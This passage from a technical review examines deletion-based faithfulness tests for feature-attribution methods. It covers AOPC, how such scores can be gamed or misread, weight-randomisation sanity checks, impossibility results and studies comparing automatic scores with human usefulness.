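Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and 12 words can be ordered in about 479 million ways. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most extreme partial orders. Keeping five was enough on most data sets, and a text of 512 tokens then took about ten minutes. The news articles required keeping 1,000, perhaps because the models combine words in ways that a narrow search misses. A search that is too narrow underestimates the range and distorts the normalised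 score.

### Vision transformers and language models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as language models process words. Picard and colleagues found deletion rankings as unstable on a vision transformer as on an older convolutional network. Insertion rankings, which are based on restoring pixels, were more stable on the convolutional network and slightly unstable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues do not find this stability reassuring, because on average 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still very unlike the training data.

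*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) found a smaller conflict between the two orders on ImageNet. A method called AGCAM did best when the most relevant patches were removed first, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165 for the paper's own method, BiCAM. BiCAM did best when the least relevant patches were removed first, with 0.548 against 0.530. It also did best on the difference between the two areas, but that combined score doesn't show that BiCAM was slightly worse at finding the most important patches.

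*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared attribution methods on convolutional networks and transformers using the same 1,000 images. The methods ranked differently from one network to another on the Pointing Game, which checks whether a heatmap's highest point falls on the labelled object. The Pointing Game is not a deletion test, but this result is another reason to repeat a comparison on the network that people will use.

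With language models, the number of deletions can decide the winner. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports how much the support for an answer drops after deleting the highest-ranked parts of the context. These are the results for three methods with LLaMA 3 8B on a question-answering data set:

| Method | 1 part deleted | 3 parts deleted | 5 parts deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
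| AttriBoT | 34.21 | 47.10 | 52.98 |
| ContextCite | 34.07 | 49.43 | 54.02 |
| TracLLM | 14.31 | 39.77 | 54.02 |

After one deletion, TracLLM scores less than half as well as the other methods, but after five it ties for first. The same paper found that the drops after deletion and the linear datamodeling score ranked methods in largely the same order. A third measure, APS, which accounts for what the model already knows, ranked them differently. The first two measures tend to favour methods that delete one part at a time, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

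The choice of which output to measure also matters. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records how often the predicted class changes, rather than how far its probability falls. A method that measures the effect of zeroing each word should have an advantage when the test uses probabilities, but according to the paper, that advantage should weaken when the test counts only changes of class.

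### What to report

Reports of deletion tests should include enough detail for readers to judge whether another reasonable version of the test would have given a different result. The first detail to report is the replacement value, which researchers should choose before seeing the results. *MambaLIFT* (2026) named the average colour as its main replacement value and fixed its method's settings before testing the method on 1,000 images that it had not used to choose those settings. It repeated the test with blurring. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, the average colour and blurring. This makes it harder to favour a method by choosing one replacement value, but it can hide a reversal in the ranking of methods between values, which separate results for each value would show.

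A report should give the results for both deletion orders, even if it also combines them, and specify whether the ranking takes account of the attributions' signs. *MambaLIFT* and *Does Explainability Transfer?* both ignore the signs. The report should also include the number and size of the steps, and preferably the whole curve, since the method that scores best can change with the stopping point. Comparisons between models also need normalised scores, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses for six language models, though with only seven prompts.

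Different metrics can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that there is no neutral choice between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which measures how well attributions predict changes in the output. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting any conflicts between them. They also point out that some methods pass certain tests automatically. For example, integrated gradients will do well on any test of whether the attributions add up to the change in the output.

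Every score should be reported with the score of a random order and a measure of how much the result varies between instances. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) provides both by comparing its attribution with five random orders for each predicted token. The attribution did better than the random orders on 91% of the tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. An average score alone would not show how often the attribution failed to beat them.

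## What a high deletion score does and does not show

A high score in a deletion test, such as a high AOPC, means that removing the features an attribution ranks first changes the model's output quickly. Researchers usually conclude more than this. For example, *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests heatmaps for models that answer questions about images, takes good deletion and insertion scores as a sign that the highlighted regions have a stronger causal effect on the responses. This is true of the altered images, since removing the regions did change the responses. But the scores do not establish whether the heatmap is a good explanation for the intact image, even if they are stable and unaffected by distribution shift.

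### Scores that ignore the size of an attribution

AOPC depends only on the order of the attributions, so it can miss errors in their sizes, even when their sum is also checked. For the earlier model f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, with every feature at 1 and a replacement value of 0, the correct attributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A method that returned 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would get the same AOPC if the test broke the tie by removing b before c, and its attributions would also add up to 1. A reader of these attributions would think that b and c hardly matter, although they supply half of the output.

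Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call a metric *value-agnostic* if it depends only on the order of the attributions. All six metrics they examined are value-agnostic, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two rank correlations. Infidelity is not, because it also depends on the attributions' values. As Shanklin and colleagues write it, infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. If the test removes one feature at a time, infidelity is 0 for the correct list above and about 0.12 for the other.

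Some users need only the order of the features. A loan refusal notice, for example, lists the principal reasons without numbers, and Zhou and Shah point out that little research has examined whether people benefit from the numbers. But a good AOPC is not evidence for a statement such as "income counted twice as much as age".

### When the best order is a bad explanation

The order itself can also be wrong. In the model f = 0.4a + 0.6(b AND c), again with every feature at 1 and a replacement value of 0, the features b and c are interchangeable. Shapley values rank a first, with 0.4 for a and 0.3 each for b and c. Removing one feature at a time ranks a last, with 0.4 for a and 0.6 each for b and c, because removing either b or c lowers the output by the full 0.6.

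| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC | AOPC minus that of the reversed order |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| a, b, c (Shapley values) | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| b, c, a (one at a time) | 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| b, a, c | 1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

The order with the highest AOPC puts a between b and c. This order lowers the output quickly, because once b is gone, removing c does not lower it further. But it is wrong as an explanation, because it ranks b above a and c below a even though b and c are identical. A method that gives b and c the same attribution must rank them next to each other, so it can score at most 0.60 and cannot get the highest AOPC.

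The last column is the combined score that Blücher and colleagues recommend. The Shapley order does better on this score here, so reporting both orders helps with this fault as well as with unstable rankings.

An attribution could also give 0.4 to a and 0.6 to b and c as a pair, which describes the model exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for group attributions like this. It proves that one number per feature cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group attributions can.

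### Searching for the highest score

A program can search directly for the deletion order that scores best, so gradients and Shapley values would be unnecessary if a high score were all that mattered. Zhou and Shah ran such a search for a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews. The sentences average 19 words, too many to try every order, so they used a beam search, as Edin and colleagues later did, and kept the 100 best partial orders. The search maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

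| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words removed before the class changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Removing single words | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only the best partial order cut this to 0.4 seconds, and the search still beat LIME, with a comprehensiveness of 0.717.

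Zhou and Shah checked whether such a search exploits quirks of the test or the model, and found few signs that it does. The search also did best on the measure in the last column of the table, which it had not optimised. When they added random noise to the rankings, the search's scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods but stayed the highest.

They then planted words in reviews with random labels, so that only the planted words could indicate the class. When they inserted a single word, both the search and LIME always ranked it first. When they inserted a whole sentence into the reviews of both classes, the search placed 67% of the planted words at the top of its ranking, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for the gradient. The gradient has less than half the search's comprehensiveness in the table, yet it found the planted words slightly more often. Deletion scores and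 tests with planted words therefore do not measure the same thing, although the two experiments used different models.

Researchers can also optimise a score without a search, by adjusting how sharp a heatmap is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid on which its method computes a heatmap. Finer grids, which give sharper heatmaps, improved the deletion score, and coarser grids improved the insertion score. The paper suggests this is why RISE does so well on insertion while the paper's method does best on deletion.

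### Changing the model to raise the score

A developer can raise the scores without changing the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, put a wrapper around a text classifier. A second network checks whether an incoming text is complete, contains only the words an explanation highlighted, or lacks those words. Complete texts go to the original classifier. If the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper reports a confidence of 0 in the class the classifier had predicted. For a review classified as positive with a confidence of 0.7, comprehensiveness might rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest value possible for that review.

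On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-weight explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's performance on complete reviews. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than LIME's 0.38 without it.

The wrapped model loses confidence when the words are missing, so the test correctly measures its behaviour on incomplete texts, but that behaviour is unrelated to how the model classifies complete ones. Because the trick requires control of the model, it is mainly a reason to distrust scores that developers report for their own models, or comparisons between models. It does not show a problem with comparing several attribution methods on one ordinary classifier.

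Evaluating explanations with a model trained on incomplete texts does not prevent gaming either. The EVAL-X test, which does this, was designed to catch systems that signal the class through their choice of words, like the two-stage classifier that Jacovi and Goldberg examined. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to encode the class in the selected words and still get the best possible EVAL-X scores.

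### Methods that share the test's assumptions

Methods that remove features start with an advantage in deletion tests, as LIME may have done in ERASER. The method and the test may also use the same replacement value, and so make the same assumption about the data. Covert and colleagues proved that, for any given distribution of the data, only one way of making a prediction from part of an instance obeys the rules of probability, which is to average the model's output over the values that the missing features could take, given the known ones. Other replacement values amount to assuming a different distribution. Setting missing features to zero assumes that they are always zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method assumes that features are independent and that all their values are equally common. Blurring does not count as removal under this definition, because a blurred region still depends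 on the original pixels.

An attribution method has an advantage in the deletion test if both use the same value to replace removed features. Repeating the test with a different value removes this advantage, but the test still assumes that removing a feature shows how that feature affected the prediction.

### Treating the score as a definition

One could reply that none of this matters, because a good explanation is by definition one that scores well. The order b, a, c would then be the best explanation of the AND model, and our impression that b and c should rank together would just be a preference for another definition.

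Zhou and Shah show that every metric defines an explanation, namely the one that scores highest on it. Every attribution method also defines a metric, because any explanation can be scored by its distance from that method's output. Each method gets the best possible score on its own metric. So if a score is only a definition, getting the top score does not show that a method is good, and researchers need some other reason to prefer one definition to another.

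The intended use of an explanation can justify judging it by deletion. Martens and Provost's customers wanted to know which words had caused a web page to be flagged, meaning that the page would pass without them. Deletion is the right criterion for that question. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that a test of faithfulness involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to give when it refuses a loan. The procedure ranks lists of a fixed length by the average Shapley value of their entries. Disclosure rules justify some of the choices behind it but do not settle others. Shanklin and colleagues add that a perfectly reliable metric can still measure the wrong requirement.

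I find the defence convincing only in such cases, where someone has asked what deletion would do.

 A heatmap that claims to show how a network reached its decision needs other evidence.

### Randomising the model's weights

A deletion score also depends only on the ranking, however it was produced. *GLIMPSE* (2025) tested maps of human attention on a model that answers questions about images. With up to 30% of each image removed, the normalised deletion score was 0.589 for the human maps and 0.782 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. The people knew nothing about the model's workings, so their maps presumably did well because people and the model need the same parts of an image to answer a question.

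Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. They replace a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. At each stage they compute a new heatmap for the same image and compare it with the original, and the two should differ if the heatmap explains what the network has learned.

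The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar to the original. But when pixels were ranked by signed attribution, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

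The outline remains because both methods multiply by the pixel values. If the background pixels of a handwritten digit are zero, gradient × input gives them zero attribution whatever the weights are, and the remaining attributions trace the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images very similar to some heatmaps. A viewer could easily take a neat outline of a bird as evidence that the network relied on the bird's pixels.

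A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a digit, although these networks had learned nothing general about digits.

The randomisation test and deletion tests can favour different methods. Deconvolution beat the gradient in Samek and colleagues' deletion tests, but Sixt and colleagues later found that deconvolution ignores the weights of the later layers. The gradient passes the randomisation test. A method that ignores much of what the model learned is a poor choice for debugging it, even if the method's AOPC is high.

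Passing the weight randomisation test is weak evidence that a method explains the network's predictions. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its heatmap would change completely after randomisation, but the heatmap would explain nothing about the predictions. Researchers can also design a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the outline of the image disappears when the weights are random.

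Failing a randomisation test is not always conclusive either. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that a partly randomised model may still make meaningful predictions, so an explanation similar to the original could be correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the images and the task can confound the comparison. If a picture contains only a digit, heatmaps for almost any network will highlight it. On tasks designed to avoid this, guided backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient. Adebayo and colleagues themselves called for more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

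### What no complete attribution can tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a whole class of methods cannot determine how a model's output would respond to a small change in one feature, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and are *linear*, so that in a model without interactions each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

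A single feature is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the instance x = 2, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete attribution | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| x up to 1, then constant at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Every complete method gives all three models an attribution of 1, so the attribution doesn't show what a small increase would do. The gradients do show this, and they differ, at 0.5, 0 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues use the middle model as an example of the gradient missing a feature's contribution. Attribution measures that contribution and the gradient measures the effect of a small change, so using either in place of the other is misleading.

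The general theorem says that for any attribution and any behaviour near the instance, some model has both. It follows that for any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two kinds of behaviour,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for each kind. A coin flip also achieves 1, with 0.5 for each.

The result depends on three conditions. The feature must be continuous or take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The possible models must also include piecewise linear functions with any chosen behaviour near the instance, which is true of reasonably large ReLU networks but not of linear models. The result concerns the worst case, so ordinary training may still produce models for which the attributions are informative.

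Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

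Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew such a conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a criterion is either applied or not, but the inference is still unsafe. For example, a model might output 1 when two features are equal and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), both features of the instance (1, 1) then have a Shapley value of zero, although changing either one would change the output.

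Their alternative is to query the model directly. For ten pixels that may contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but the method answers the question the user asked.

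SHAP and integrated gradients can do well in deletion tests without contradicting the theorem. These tests replace features entirely, often with the same baseline the attribution method uses, and a method can predict the effect of that well while giving no information about the effect of small changes. A loan applicant deciding what to change should therefore not trust a method just because it has a high AOPC.

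### Comparing scores with what people can do

Zhou and Shah would rather see *demonstrable utility*, a measurable benefit to someone who uses the explanation. A few studies have checked whether automatic scores predict that benefit.

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested deletion scores against human guesses. For the deletion test, Nguyen removed up to ten words. For the human test, crowd workers saw a film review or a newsgroup post with the 10 or 20 highest-ranked words highlighted, and guessed which class a neural network had predicted. Nguyen deliberately included many texts that the network had misclassified, so reading the text was not enough to guess the prediction. Over 400 workers took part for each data set, making 8,100 guesses about reviews and 7,200 about posts.

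| Method | Reviews: AOPC | Reviews: correct guesses | Posts: AOPC | Posts: correct guesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random words | 0.008 | 52.2% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.213 | 79.8% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.243 | 85.1% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
| Removing single words | 0.244 | 86.8% | 0.142 | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.142 | 79.0% |

AOPC and the workers' results both clearly separated real explanations from random words. On the reviews, both also ranked LIME with few samples below the other methods. Among the best three methods, the differences in AOPC were tiny and the workers' results showed no consistent order. When Nguyen replaced some of the gradient's top ten words with random ones, AOPC and the workers' accuracy fell together.

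The link was weaker for individual explanations. The correlation between AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly was highest when the network had wrongly predicted the negative class, at 0.37 for reviews and 0.34 for posts. It was about 0.15 for reviews the network had classified correctly, where workers could often guess from the text alone. It was −0.16 for one group of correctly classified posts.

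One post shows how an explanation can score well on deletion but poorly with people. The network confidently assigned the post to the Christianity newsgroup because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary", and deleting a few of them changed the prediction. Most workers guessed atheism. The explanation was probably faithful to a network that had learned accidental patterns, but those patterns meant nothing to the workers. Their failure is evidence about how useful the explanation was to them, but only weak evidence that it was unfaithful.

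A larger study of images gives only indirect evidence about deletion. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay people looked at photographs, each with a network's predicted label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The photographs included some that the network had mislabeled and some that had been altered to fool it.

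| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct decisions | Dog breeds: correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmap of the most noticeable object comes from a separate program that does not use the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. Extremal perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible, much as the preservation game does. On dog breeds, people who saw its heatmaps did significantly worse than people who saw no heatmaps. Optimising a removal criterion therefore did not make these heatmaps helpful, although Nguyen and colleagues did not compute their deletion scores.

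The study's automatic scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that people drew around the object. Their correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. These low correlations count against using overlap as a stand-in for usefulness, but they don't test AOPC.

The results were also less negative for ordinary photographs. When the researchers weighted unaltered ImageNet photographs by how often each kind occurs in practice, participants' accuracy was 84.8% when they saw only the classifier's confidence and up to 88.8% when they also saw a heatmap. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who saw similar training images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

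Null results from such experiments should be interpreted carefully, because a yes-or-no answer records little of what a person understood. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) points out that people can get such answers right by luck, and that the answers may be too crude to detect a real benefit. The same caution applies to Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study of fraud reviews, which found no reliable gain in accuracy.
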